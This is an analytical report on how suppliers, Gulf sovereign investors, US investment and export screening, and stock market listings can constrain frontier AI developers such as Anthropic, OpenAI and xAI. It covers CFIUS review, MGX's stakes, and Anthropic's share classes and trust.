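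If a supplier published its allocation rule, everyone would know in advance how it would divide scarce capacity. The supplier couldn't quietly favor its own AI division or punish a developer for buying elsewhere. The simplest rule gives each customer the same fraction of its order, but customers can exploit it. Suppose a supplier has 60 units and customers order 100, so each gets 60% of its order. A customer that needs 30 units would get 18. By ordering 50 instead, it would raise total orders to 120 and its own share to 25 units. Non-refundable deposits would discourage this but favor rich developers. A rule based on the size of existing contracts would favor already dominant companies. Publishing individual orders would reveal competitors' plans to one another, so the supplier should publish only the rule and let an auditor check its compliance.

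Security standards could require developers to protect their models against theft and keep records of who starts large training runs. Cloud companies could check some of this because they can measure how much computing power a customer uses. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. A cloud provider could help verify such a figure, but it couldn't tell from the amount of computing alone whether staff were using the strongest models for a legitimate purpose.

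The main objection is that these cloud companies compete with the developers they would be checking. They could use the records to learn a competitor's plans, or claim a security breach as an excuse to cut it off. To prevent this, independent assessors could examine the records and tell the supplier only whether the developer had passed, and the supplier could be required to get their agreement before cutting off service on security grounds. If Anthropic leases equipment directly, as it plans to, cloud companies would have less information about its computing. That would protect Anthropic from its competitors, but make it more important for assessors to have their own right of access.

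## Gulf sovereign investment and foreign investment screening

Frontier AI developers have sought money from the oil-rich states of the Persian Gulf as well as from their suppliers. A state fund may want a return like any other investor, but it also answers to a government, which may want access to the technology or influence over how a developer uses it. The US government can review some foreign investments for this reason. It also decides who may buy American AI chips and has used that power to set conditions for Gulf companies.

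### Who holds what

MGX, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi, is the only Gulf investor known to have bought into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its founding partners were Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, and G42, an AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi’s MGX raises Dh180 billion from institutional, elite investors* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* reports that MGX also manages money for institutions in Asia, Europe and elsewhere, so it isn't purely a state fund.

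MGX hasn't disclosed the size of its stake in Anthropic, but its spokesperson put the unrealized gain at about $20 billion on 19 November 2026, when the shares closed at $97.17 (Varghese 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). That price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.76 trillion, so MGX must have owned more than 1.1% of it. MGX probably owned less than 5%, because Anthropic's prospectus names only Amazon and Alphabet as significant shareholders and doesn't name investors with less than 5% unless they are selling, as Asianet Newsable explains.

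MGX helped lead OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026. The three largest investors' commitments left at most $12 billion for MGX and everyone else.

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) joined three Anthropic funding rounds between September 2025 and May 2026, according to Darasha's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that Anthropic called QIA a "significant" investor in the first round. The amounts QIA invested aren't public.

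Saudi state money has gone mainly to Elon Musk's companies. HUMAIN, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), invested $3 billion in xAI around the time of xAI's merger with SpaceX, according to Semafor's *Gulf’s SpaceX investors could be set for windfall following IPO* (2026). PIF and Kuwait's state fund each ordered $1 billion to $5 billion of shares in SpaceX's listing, according to people familiar with the orders cited in Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026), though the orders don't show how many shares either fund received. PIF also discussed investing in OpenAI, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI Has Discussed Raising Money From Saudi Arabia, Indian Investors*, but it isn't known to have done so.

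| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI, now part of SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Several rounds; at most $12 billion in March 2026 | Over $20 billion at the price of 19 November 2026 | Joined xAI's $20 billion round; amount undisclosed |
| QIA (Qatar) | None known | Three rounds; amounts undisclosed | Joined xAI rounds; amounts undisclosed |
| PIF and HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | Talks only | None known | $3 billion in xAI; PIF also ordered SpaceX shares |
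| Kuwait Investment Authority | None known | None known | Ordered SpaceX shares |
| Oman Investment Authority | None known | None known | Joined xAI rounds; amounts undisclosed |

Most of these figures come from the investors or from press reports, because the listed companies don't have to disclose stakes this small. Semafor noted that 1% of SpaceX would be worth around $15 billion, so even a multibillion-dollar stake may not appear in the filing.

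The votes attached to these stakes give Gulf funds almost no formal power. The shares MGX bought in Anthropic's public offering carry one vote each, but it isn't known which class it bought earlier. Even an investor with 5% of the company, all in Class A, would have only about 3.5% of the general vote, because all Class A shares together carry 49.9% of it, as Financial Express explained, and Amazon's and Alphabet's combined stake of about 28% carries none. Gulf funds have no effective say over who sits on the boards of SpaceX and OpenAI Group either. A Gulf fund that wanted influence would have to get it from information, a contract, or the developer's hope of more money.

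### Which investments the US can review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal departments, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments for national security risk. It can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of a US business. Its regulations define control as the power to determine, direct or decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it. Votes, board seats, a special share or a contract can all confer control. An investor that buys 10% or less of the votes purely as a passive investment doesn't meet this test.

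Congress widened the committee's authority in 2018. It can now review smaller investments in companies that have critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets any of three rights:

- access to important technical information that isn't public
- a seat on the board, an observer at its meetings, or the right to nominate either
- a part in major decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting its shares

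Frontier AI developers probably fall within this rule. SpaceX builds rockets, and the US has long controlled rocket technology. OpenAI and Anthropic have very many users, and the rule covers many companies that hold certain kinds of sensitive data on more than a million people. Whether an AI model itself counts as critical technology depends on the export control lists, which change.

Suppose a fund owned by a Gulf state pays $10 billion for non-voting shares that make up 1% of a developer worth $1 trillion. The developer holds sensitive data, so the 2018 rule applies to it. Whether CFIUS can review the investment depends on what the fund gets besides the shares.

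| What the fund gets besides its shares | Can CFIUS review the investment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary financial reports | No | The fund has neither control nor any of the three rights |
| An observer at board meetings | Yes | Observer rights are enough, even without votes |
| Briefings on how the developer trains its models | Yes, if they include important non-public technical information | Access to that information is enough |
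| A power to veto the choice of chief executive | Yes | This could amount to control |
| An expectation that it will invest another $10 billion next year | Probably not | The developer may want to please the fund, but the fund has no right to decide anything |

The first and last rows describe the same legal rights, but the investor's practical influence may differ greatly between them. The screening rules are based on rights and access to information because officials can find these in contracts. An investor's influence over a company that hopes to receive the investor's next payment is much harder to define.

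Even a tiny stake can matter if it gives the investor access to information. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, who used to review foreign investments for the State Department, told ProPublica that the key question about Chinese investors in SpaceX was whether they had obtained non-public information about its technology or strategy. The same question applies to MGX, whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser and could use such information in that role.

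Companies can usually choose whether to notify CFIUS of a deal. They must notify it if a fund in which a foreign state has at least 49% acquires at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business, and they may have to if the business has technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor. Not filing saves time, but CFIUS can start a review itself, even after a deal has closed, and can recommend that the president order an investor to sell its shares, as SpaceX warned investors.

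### How a review leads to conditions

CFIUS has up to 30 days to assess a short filing, called a declaration. A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days, which can lead to an investigation of up to 45 more. CFIUS can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, and the president then has 15 days to decide, so the formal limits add up to 120 days. The process can take longer because companies often negotiate over a draft first and sometimes withdraw their notice and file it again. The potential for delay gives CFIUS some of the bargaining power that a slow review by the attorneys general could have had over OpenAI.

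CFIUS may clear a deal on condition that the parties sign a mitigation agreement. For a Gulf fund's investment in an AI developer, the agreement might bar the fund from seeing the developer's models or research, keep the fund's representatives off the board, and require a government-approved security officer. It would normally also require regular compliance reports and let officials inspect the company. One or more federal agencies monitor the agreement, often with help from an outside auditor paid by the company.

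Mitigation can also give the government lasting control. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing plants. A government could in principle ask for a similar share in an AI developer. This would check the developer's owners but also give one president more say over the technology.

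CFIUS can only impose conditions that address a national security risk arising from the transaction. It could stop a Gulf fund from learning how a developer trains its models, but it would struggle to justify requiring whistleblower protections or an expiry date for founder control as a condition of approving a passive 1% stake. Its monitoring methods would be useful for checking compliance with such requirements, but another outsider would have to get the developer to accept the conditions.

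SpaceX faces a second form of screening as a government contractor. Some of its contracts may require facility security clearances, which oblige it to maintain measures with the Department of War against foreign ownership, control or influence. A government can enforce these measures without waiting for a new investment, because the contractor wants to keep its clearance.

The maximum penalty for breaking a mitigation agreement is $5 million, the value of the transaction or the value of the offender's stake in the business, whichever is greatest. Actual penalties have been much smaller. The largest that CFIUS has announced is $60 million, which T-Mobile agreed to pay because, after its merger with Sprint, it failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly. In another case, the penalty was $8.5 million after a company's majority shareholders removed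 all of its independent directors, including the one responsible for security. An agreement that relies on independent directors to enforce a condition should therefore specify what happens if the owners dismiss them.

### Faster approval for favored investors

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a fast-track process for investors from allied and partner countries, provided that they avoid close ties with US adversaries, especially China. He also called for an end to open-ended mitigation agreements, with future agreements requiring specific actions that companies can complete within a set time. The Treasury announced in May 2025 that it would build a portal to collect information from known investors before they file.

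The Gulf states have more to gain from a fast track for investment review than some closer US allies. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK are already exempt from parts of the authority of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), but the Gulf states are not. A fast track rewards investors for cutting ties with China and spares officials from asking the same fund the same questions each time. But a faster review also gives a developer less reason to offer concessions to avoid delay. Conditions that end once a fixed task is done also offer little protection if a state investor's interests later change.

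British screening would probably miss a small stake too. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, investors must notify the government when their shares or votes in a company working in a sensitive field, such as AI, pass 25%, 50% or 75%. The government can examine smaller stakes if they give the investor material influence over the company's policy. The Act also applies to British buyers, whereas CFIUS can review only foreign ones, so in principle the British government could stop a domestic billionaire from taking over an AI developer.

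In the EU, each member state decides whether to block an investment, while the European Commission and other members can comment. Negotiators agreed in December 2025 on new rules that would require every member to have a screening system. EU governments also invest alongside Gulf funds. MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the French developer Mistral plan data centers in France with up to three gigawatts of computing capacity. Varghese reports that Mistral will get priority access. MGX's money will therefore help a European developer compete with American companies that MGX also partly owns.

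### Amodei's memo and the next investment

In a message leaked in July 2025, Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he acknowledged that this would "enrich dictators" and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he called the idea that no bad person should benefit from Anthropic's success "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest and argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it.

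Amodei had earlier argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the memo with Anthropic's reputation for putting safety first. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called it an ethical reversal but thought the dilemma might be unavoidable. The charge of inconsistency is fair because, although OpenAI and xAI also took Gulf money, Anthropic had made a stronger public case for keeping authoritarian governments from controlling AI.

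Amodei could answer that a passive shareholder profits if Anthropic succeeds but can't direct its models. This is a good answer unless the developer needs more money from the investor. The investor can then make its next payment conditional on getting something, such as early access to a model or a data center in its own country.

The bargaining formulas used earlier for attorneys general can show how much such a threat might be worth. Suppose that a fund is expected to supply $10 billion of the next round, and replacing that money would cost the developer 25% of it, or $2.5 billion. If there is a 30% chance that the fund would really withhold its money, the most the developer should concede is:

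0.30 × $2.5 billion = $750 million

If the fund already has a $20 billion stake and refusing would reduce its value by 1%, refusal would cost the fund $200 million. Equal bargaining would then produce a concession worth:

($750 million − $200 million) / 2 = $275 million

That is a lot of influence for an investor with no votes, and CFIUS might have no authority over it. But if withholding money reduced the value of the fund's stake by 4%, the fund would lose $800 million and gain nothing from its threat, unless it could profit elsewhere. MGX also owns parts of Anthropic's rivals. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX talks AI investment strategy, deal access* reports that MGX sees OpenAI as strong with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics. If MGX withheld money from Anthropic, it might recover some of its loss by investing the money in a competitor.

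How much Anthropic needed Gulf money is uncertain. QIA was one of more than a dozen investors in the $13 billion round of September 2025, according to Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025). MGX helped lead the $30 billion round in February 2026, which suggests that Gulf money mattered more in that round. Other firms led the $65 billion round in May, when MGX was planning to invest only about $10 billion a year across all its companies. Anthropic could probably have replaced MGX, at some cost.

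Amodei's case was therefore stronger in July 2025 than by the end of 2026, when Anthropic had plenty of cash and more willing investors than it needed. It also depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Other developers can make the same claim about themselves, and if each accepts Gulf money for that reason, none gains an advantage over the others. Promising not to give state investors any special access would have protected Anthropic better than refusing their money, and would have cost it less. As far as is publicly known, neither Anthropic nor its competitors have made such a promise in a form that outsiders could enforce.

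### The buyers Anthropic turned away

Anthropic had been more selective in 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its 8% stake in the company. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, citing national security, according to unnamed sources in a CNBC report relayed by The Block. The founders weren't running the sale, but they had the right to reject buyers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*.

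FTX's sale of Anthropic shares still brought in Gulf state money. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that the largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment Company, has ties to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala and agreed to pay nearly $500 million for 16 million shares, more than half the value of the sale. Anthropic hasn't publicly explained why a Saudi buyer would have been a greater security risk than one linked to Abu Dhabi.

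Anthropic could easily refuse Saudi investors in the 2024 sale of FTX's Anthropic shares, because the money went to FTX's estate and there were plenty of other buyers. A year later, refusing Gulf investors would have meant giving up some of its own funding. The 2024 sale was also less risky, since a buyer of existing shares has no further payment to withhold.

Now that Anthropic has listed, it cannot choose who buys its shares on the market. A Saudi fund could buy a small stake through a broker, and CFIUS would normally have no authority to review the purchase. But the fund would get no private information from Anthropic and no power over its next funding round. A Saudi purchase on the stock market would therefore raise less concern about influence than a private investment by a fund that Anthropic approved.

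### Conditions on G42 and on chips for the Gulf

The US government has its own bargaining power over the Gulf states, because they want American chips and need export licences to get the most advanced ones. It has used that power over G42. American officials worried that the company's ties to Chinese suppliers could give China access to advanced technology. G42 said it would remove Chinese equipment, and by early 2024 it said it had sold its investments in China.

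In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed what they called a binding agreement, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments about security and responsible use of AI. The deal gave Microsoft a say over a customer, since G42 would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft demanded governance conditions from G42 because the US government's support for the partnership depended on them. Suppliers have had little reason to demand such conditions from OpenAI or Anthropic.

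The projects became much larger in May 2025, when the UAE and the US announced a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the first gigawatt, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The UAE committed to align its security rules with American ones and to finance data centers in the US at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements that the department would monitor.

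| Condition | What is public | What outsiders have verified |
|---|---|---|
| G42 cuts its ties with Chinese suppliers and investments | The commitment and G42's own statements | No public audit; the assets could also have gone to a related owner |
| Microsoft and G42 keep AI services secure and use them responsibly | The agreement's existence and general aims | No public audit |
| G42 and HUMAIN secure their chips and report on them | The limit on chips and a general description of the requirements | The Commerce Department monitors them but hasn't published results |
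| The UAE finances matching data centers in the US | The commitment in outline | Individual investments are public, but not whether they would have happened anyway |

MGX's purchase of Aligned Data Centers, an American company, shows why the last commitment is hard to check. Buying existing data centers doesn't increase American computing capacity. MGX and its partners have committed a further $5 billion to expanding Aligned, which might increase capacity, unless another investor would have paid for the same expansion.

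The chip export conditions are likely to stay enforceable for longer than most conditions on investment. Gulf companies will want new chips every few years, so the US can withhold the next licence if they break their promises, just as an investor can withhold its next payment. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, so if MGX tried to pressure an American developer, the US government could delay G42's chips in response. But it can't easily take back chips already in Abu Dhabi, and an administration that wants Gulf investment may be reluctant to withhold licences.

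These conditions mostly protect American interests by keeping advanced chips away from China. The published terms cover much less of how Gulf governments may use AI on their own citizens. A ruler who complied with every security rule could still use the data centers for surveillance or to replace officials who might refuse his orders. To limit that risk, the US or Microsoft would have to set conditions on how the government uses the models as well as on who can access the chips, and require outside access to records of that use.

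## Stock market listings

A developer that lists its shares can no longer choose its shareholders, but it raises a lot of money without negotiating with each investor. Several outsiders take part in a listing, but most can ask only for better disclosure, a lower price or more time.

### How a US listing works

The first public sign of a stock market listing is often a short notice like the one Anthropic published on 1 June 2026, which gave no price or number of shares.

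| Step | What happens | Who can ask for what | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential draft | The company sends a draft S-1 to the SEC | SEC staff can ask for fuller or clearer disclosure; the public can't see the draft | 1 June |
| SEC comments | Staff send questions and the company revises | As above; underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, also check the claims | June to October |
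| Public S-1 | The company publishes the document at least 15 days before the roadshow | Anyone can object; the exchange applies its listing rules | 26 October |
| Roadshow | Executives present the company and banks collect orders | Large investors can ask for a lower price, more shares or different terms | November |
| Pricing | The SEC lets the registration take effect; the company and its banks set the price | Investors can still withdraw their orders | 18 November, at $83 a share |
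| Lock-up | Existing holders wait before selling | Underwriters negotiate the length | 180 days for most holders, with early releases |

The SEC's bargaining power comes from its control over timing. By law, a registration statement takes effect 20 days after the company files it, unless the company delays the date. Companies almost always include a standard sentence that delays the date until the SEC agrees, as Anthropic did on the cover of its S-1. A company could leave that sentence out, but few banks would sell the shares while the SEC still had questions, and the SEC could suspend the offering if it found the registration statement false or incomplete.

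Waiting did Anthropic little harm, since during the review it signed agreements to sell $30 billion of notes to Google and $42 billion to Broadcom, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), in which a deal lawyer compares the seven drafts of the S-1. The lawyer infers from the edits that SEC staff objected to some of Anthropic's boasts. Anthropic removed a claim to "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" and added caveats about how it calculates run-rate revenue.

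The first draft contained no special share for the founders. Anthropic added it in a later amendment, during the SEC's review. The SEC could require Anthropic to explain the share to investors, but it had no authority to decide whether seven people should have that much power. In 1988 the SEC had tried to regulate voting rights more directly, by adopting a rule to stop exchanges from listing companies that took votes away from existing shareholders. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1990 because Congress hadn't given the SEC authority over how companies divide power among shareholders.

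State regulators used to judge offerings on their merits. Massachusetts barred ordinary investors from buying into Apple's 1980 offering because it thought the shares were too expensive. In 1996 Congress ended this kind of review for shares listed on national exchanges. States can still investigate fraud, and state officials who help run pension funds can decline to buy.

Exchanges require most companies to have a majority of independent directors and independent committees for pay and nominations, but they exempt controlled companies from these rules. They also restrict companies from reducing existing shareholders' voting rights after listing, but a company can avoid this restriction by creating shares with unequal votes before it lists.

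Index providers could exert more pressure, because funds that track an index have to buy the companies in it. In 2017 S&P barred companies with several classes of shares from joining the S&P 500, after the social media company Snap sold shares with no votes. It dropped the ban in 2023. If S&P had kept the ban, Anthropic's founders would have had to weigh their special share against demand from funds that track the index.

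Investors had the most direct chance to object, but few seem to have tried. DT Next's *Corporate experiment* reports that Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, and that few of them asked about governance. One investor told the outlet, "You have to own it. The question is at what price?" Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?*, citing the Financial Times, reports that existing investors received favorable treatment in the share allocation. Some could sell on the first day in exchange for locking up the rest of their holdings, so investors did bargain with Anthropic over when they could sell.

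Anthropic also set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Individual investors can rarely negotiate terms, so selling to them makes a company less dependent on funds that can.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, early investors, staff and founders | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
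| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the seven co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |

Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake, the buyers would get votes that Amazon never had. But Class A would still have 49.9% of the vote, so each existing Class A share would carry slightly less voting power.

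Anthropic issued the founders' share immediately before the offering, which made it a controlled company when it listed on Nasdaq. Reuters reported that it uses the resulting exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. Its audit and pay committees still have only independent directors.

The founders lose their special share once most of them have left, but it has no fixed expiry date. Until then, departures concentrate control further. Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four people control the share while all seven remain, and three would control it if two left. All seven have stayed since founding the company in 2021, so they may still hold the share throughout the next few years, when AI could change fastest.

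When the founders' share ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms. Shareholders can then replace only about a third of the directors at a time, which slows a hostile takeover. The trust would still choose a majority of the board. If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission acquired the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

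### Why public shareholders can't win a vote

If a shareholder proposed after the offering that Anthropic move to one vote per share, the seven founders would have about 61.3% of the vote and all other shareholders about 38.7%. Each founder's own Class A shares carry about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express, which adds up to about 11.2% for the seven. Founder LLC gives them the other 50.1%.

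| Who supports the proposal | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the seven founders | 38.7% | 61.3% | Fails |
| Everyone except four founders | 43.5% | 56.5% | Fails |
| Every Class A share, but not Founder LLC | 49.9% | 50.1% | Fails |
| 60% of Class A votes, with the founders tied | 60% | 40% | Passes |

In the second row, four founders together can outvote everyone else, including the other three founders. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A buyers can't change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

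The last row is the exception because, if the founders tie, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as everyone else's shares, so public shareholders can decide the outcome. A tie requires an even number of founders to vote, perhaps after one has left. Even then, a shareholder proposal is usually only advice to the board. Under Delaware law, directors must approve a change to the certificate of incorporation before shareholders can vote on it.

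The founders' control doesn't shrink as they give up their wealth. The Straits Times reported that they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. If they donated that much of their current holdings and the recipients voted independently, the founders' own shares would carry about 2% of the vote, but Founder LLC would still have 50.1%. The pledge reduces their financial incentive to take risks, but it also means they would lose less money than other shareholders if they ran the company badly.

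### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

Mowshowitz's claim that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help is plausible, but the cover of Anthropic's S-1 doesn't settle it. Anthropic states there that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the company's directors, which leaves room for exceptions. It also states that employees' Class E shares vote only on certain limited matters, which it doesn't name there.

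Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the structure, described a narrower power to DT Next, saying that a board committee controlled by the founders can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. The two accounts may describe the same mechanism, if the committee needs the employees' votes to succeed. Fried thinks the changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally altering how Anthropic governs itself.

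The trust chooses four of the seven directors, so a single appointment can decide who has the majority. If the founders could reject one of the trust's choices, the trust would freely choose three directors, the founders would elect three, and the seventh would need the founders' approval. The trust could still keep the founders' allies out of that seat by refusing to propose them. But if the founders could also pick the replacement, they would choose four directors and the trust would lose its majority.

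Stockholders had some power to override the trust long before the listing. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who worked on the design, says that a supermajority of stockholders can act as a check, and that the required supermajority grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

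An override by founders and employees would better protect the trust against investors who want more profit, but would weaken it against Anthropic's own leaders, whom it most needs to be able to check. Employees may not be a good safeguard either. Most of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman in 2023, when many of them stood to gain from a pending share sale.

### Should shareholders have so little power?

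Anthropic justifies this structure by arguing that its decisions will affect people who own no shares. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to balance investors' interests against the public benefit at "key junctures". Suppose the board delays a model for six months because it might be dangerous, and the delay costs $20 billion in revenue. Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, Anthropic's can't replace the directors, so the board can accept the loss.

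Anthropic told buyers that its decisions might hurt the value of their shares, so they can't easily claim it misled them about that risk. Underwood expects the company to "do things in favour of safety rather than in favour of making money".

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, object that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors who want profit and then let self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up. They think this conflict may be impossible to manage. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000, and that board later sued Unilever. Fortune (2026) counts only three for-profit companies that have given such guardians power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, which it calls a spectacular failure; OpenAI, which it says has melted down once; and Anthropic.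 Three cases are too few to predict how Anthropic will turn out, but they suggest that these arrangements come under strain when a decision costs a lot of money.

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, is waiting to see how the structure works. Its director, Glenn Davis, said that the founders "are accountable to themselves". Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and that Anthropic's S-1 plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

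The argument for protecting the board from shareholders supports the trust much better than it supports the founders' share. The trust already chose a majority of directors, so public shareholders couldn't have taken over the board even if the founders' share hadn't existed. The share gave the founders the other three seats and the deciding vote on shareholder proposals. It also let them approve or block any merger or change to the certificate that came to a shareholder vote. Anthropic could reply that three hostile directors would make the company hard to run, but letting the trust choose more directors would have met that concern without giving the founders more power.

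### How SpaceX's listing compares

SpaceX's June 2026 listing gave outsiders even less power over its leader. Elon Musk had 85.1% of the votes before the offering, and no trust appoints any directors. Objections from the pension funds and the Council of Institutional Investors didn't change this. The council also criticized Anthropic's voting arrangements, but only Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves and deal with directors they didn't choose.

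SpaceX is also harder for shareholders to sue because it is incorporated in Texas. Musk moved its incorporation there from Delaware in 2024, soon after a Delaware judge cancelled his Tesla pay package, a decision that a higher court later reversed. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before suing directors on the company's behalf. A 3% stake in SpaceX would be worth about $45 billion, far more than the $1 billion that a pension fund might hold.

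Delaware has no such general ownership threshold, but in 2025 it made suits against controlling shareholders harder to win. Claims about a benefit corporation's public purpose have their own rules. The Legal 500 describes two recent Delaware cases. Shareholders of the internet company Cloudflare sued when its founders tried to increase their control seven years after listing. A Meta shareholder challenged the company's plan to issue nonvoting shares, which would help preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control. The lawyer advises founders to design their control before they sell any shares to the public. Anthropic did this, so buyers had notice of the founders' power and would find it hard to challenge in court.

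Investors may also have to give up public trials. In September 2025 the SEC announced that it would no longer delay a listing because a company requires investors to take securities claims to private arbitration. If a company required arbitration, its investors could still seek compensation, but the public might never see the evidence.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI faced more official scrutiny before its planned listing than Anthropic did. It filed its confidential draft in June 2026 despite the letter the ten attorneys general had sent the SEC about Altman's investments. Within days, 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). New York subpoenaed documents on advertising, user data, the treatment of children and older people, OpenAI's models and its internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

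The investigation gives states more bargaining power than the letter did. OpenAI would probably have to describe it in its S-1 and warn investors about possible penalties. Its banks would also rather sell shares after a settlement than during a dispute with most of the country's attorneys general. States could therefore ask for changes in return for settling quickly. But the subjects New York listed mostly concern consumer protection, so a settlement is more likely to restrict advertising to teenagers than to reform OpenAI's board. The letter about Altman's investments came closer to the question of who controls the company, but its signatories had nothing to withhold from OpenAI in exchange for changes.

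OpenAI later postponed the listing. The investigation may have contributed, but so may the Hugging Face attack in July, and OpenAI could keep raising private money while it waited. Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offering price within days of the listing, and Mint suggests that this could make investors more demanding when OpenAI resumes its plans to list. If OpenAI has trouble selling its shares in 2027, investors could ask for governance terms that nobody could have obtained from Anthropic, though they may not want to.

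### What outsiders gained

Outsiders mainly gain information from Anthropic's listing. Before it, they had to rely largely on what Anthropic chose to publish about the trust. The company must now publish audited annual accounts and quarterly financial reports. It must also announce within four business days when a director leaves or when it amends its certificate of incorporation without a shareholder vote, which would make a change to the founders' powers much harder to hide.

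Anthropic is also liable for what it told buyers. If its registration statement contained an important false statement, people who bought shares in the offering can recover their losses without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. Damages are roughly:

damages = number of shares × fall in price caused by the falsehood

The offering comprised 980 million shares, plus about 147 million that the underwriters took under an option to sell more. If a false statement about the trust's independence had inflated the share price by $10, and all the original buyers still held their shares, they could claim about $11.3 billion, which is a strong reason to describe the trust accurately.

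People who bought later, on the exchange, may struggle to use this rule. In 2023 the Supreme Court held, in a case against the software company Slack, that buyers must show that their shares came from the registration statement they are challenging. This is easier when a lock-up keeps all other shares off the market. At Anthropic, insiders other than the founders could sell around 315 million shares from the first day of trading. Later buyers usually can't tell which kind of share they have bought. They could still sue for fraud, but they would have to prove that Anthropic knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

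Securities law also protects investors, not the public. If Anthropic's leaders secretly used its best model to gain power over competitors or a government, the share price might rise. Shareholders would then have no loss to recover, and outsiders harmed by this would have no claim under securities law.

Outsiders won almost no conditions on the companies' power from the Anthropic and SpaceX listings. No regulator or investor is known to have secured independent appointments, audits for hidden loyalties or a limit on who may use the strongest models. Anthropic created a board committee on safety and risk, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But nobody is known to have demanded it in return for buying shares, and the board could presumably change the committee's duties later.

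### Does a listing strengthen outsiders later?

Outsiders can monitor a company more easily after it lists its stock, but they usually have less power to bargain with it. Anthropic had about $250 billion after its offering, more than three times what it had to pay on its computing commitments within a year, so it can ignore an investor's demands for some time. Private investors' special rights also usually end at a listing, and the shareholders who replace them are too scattered to negotiate.

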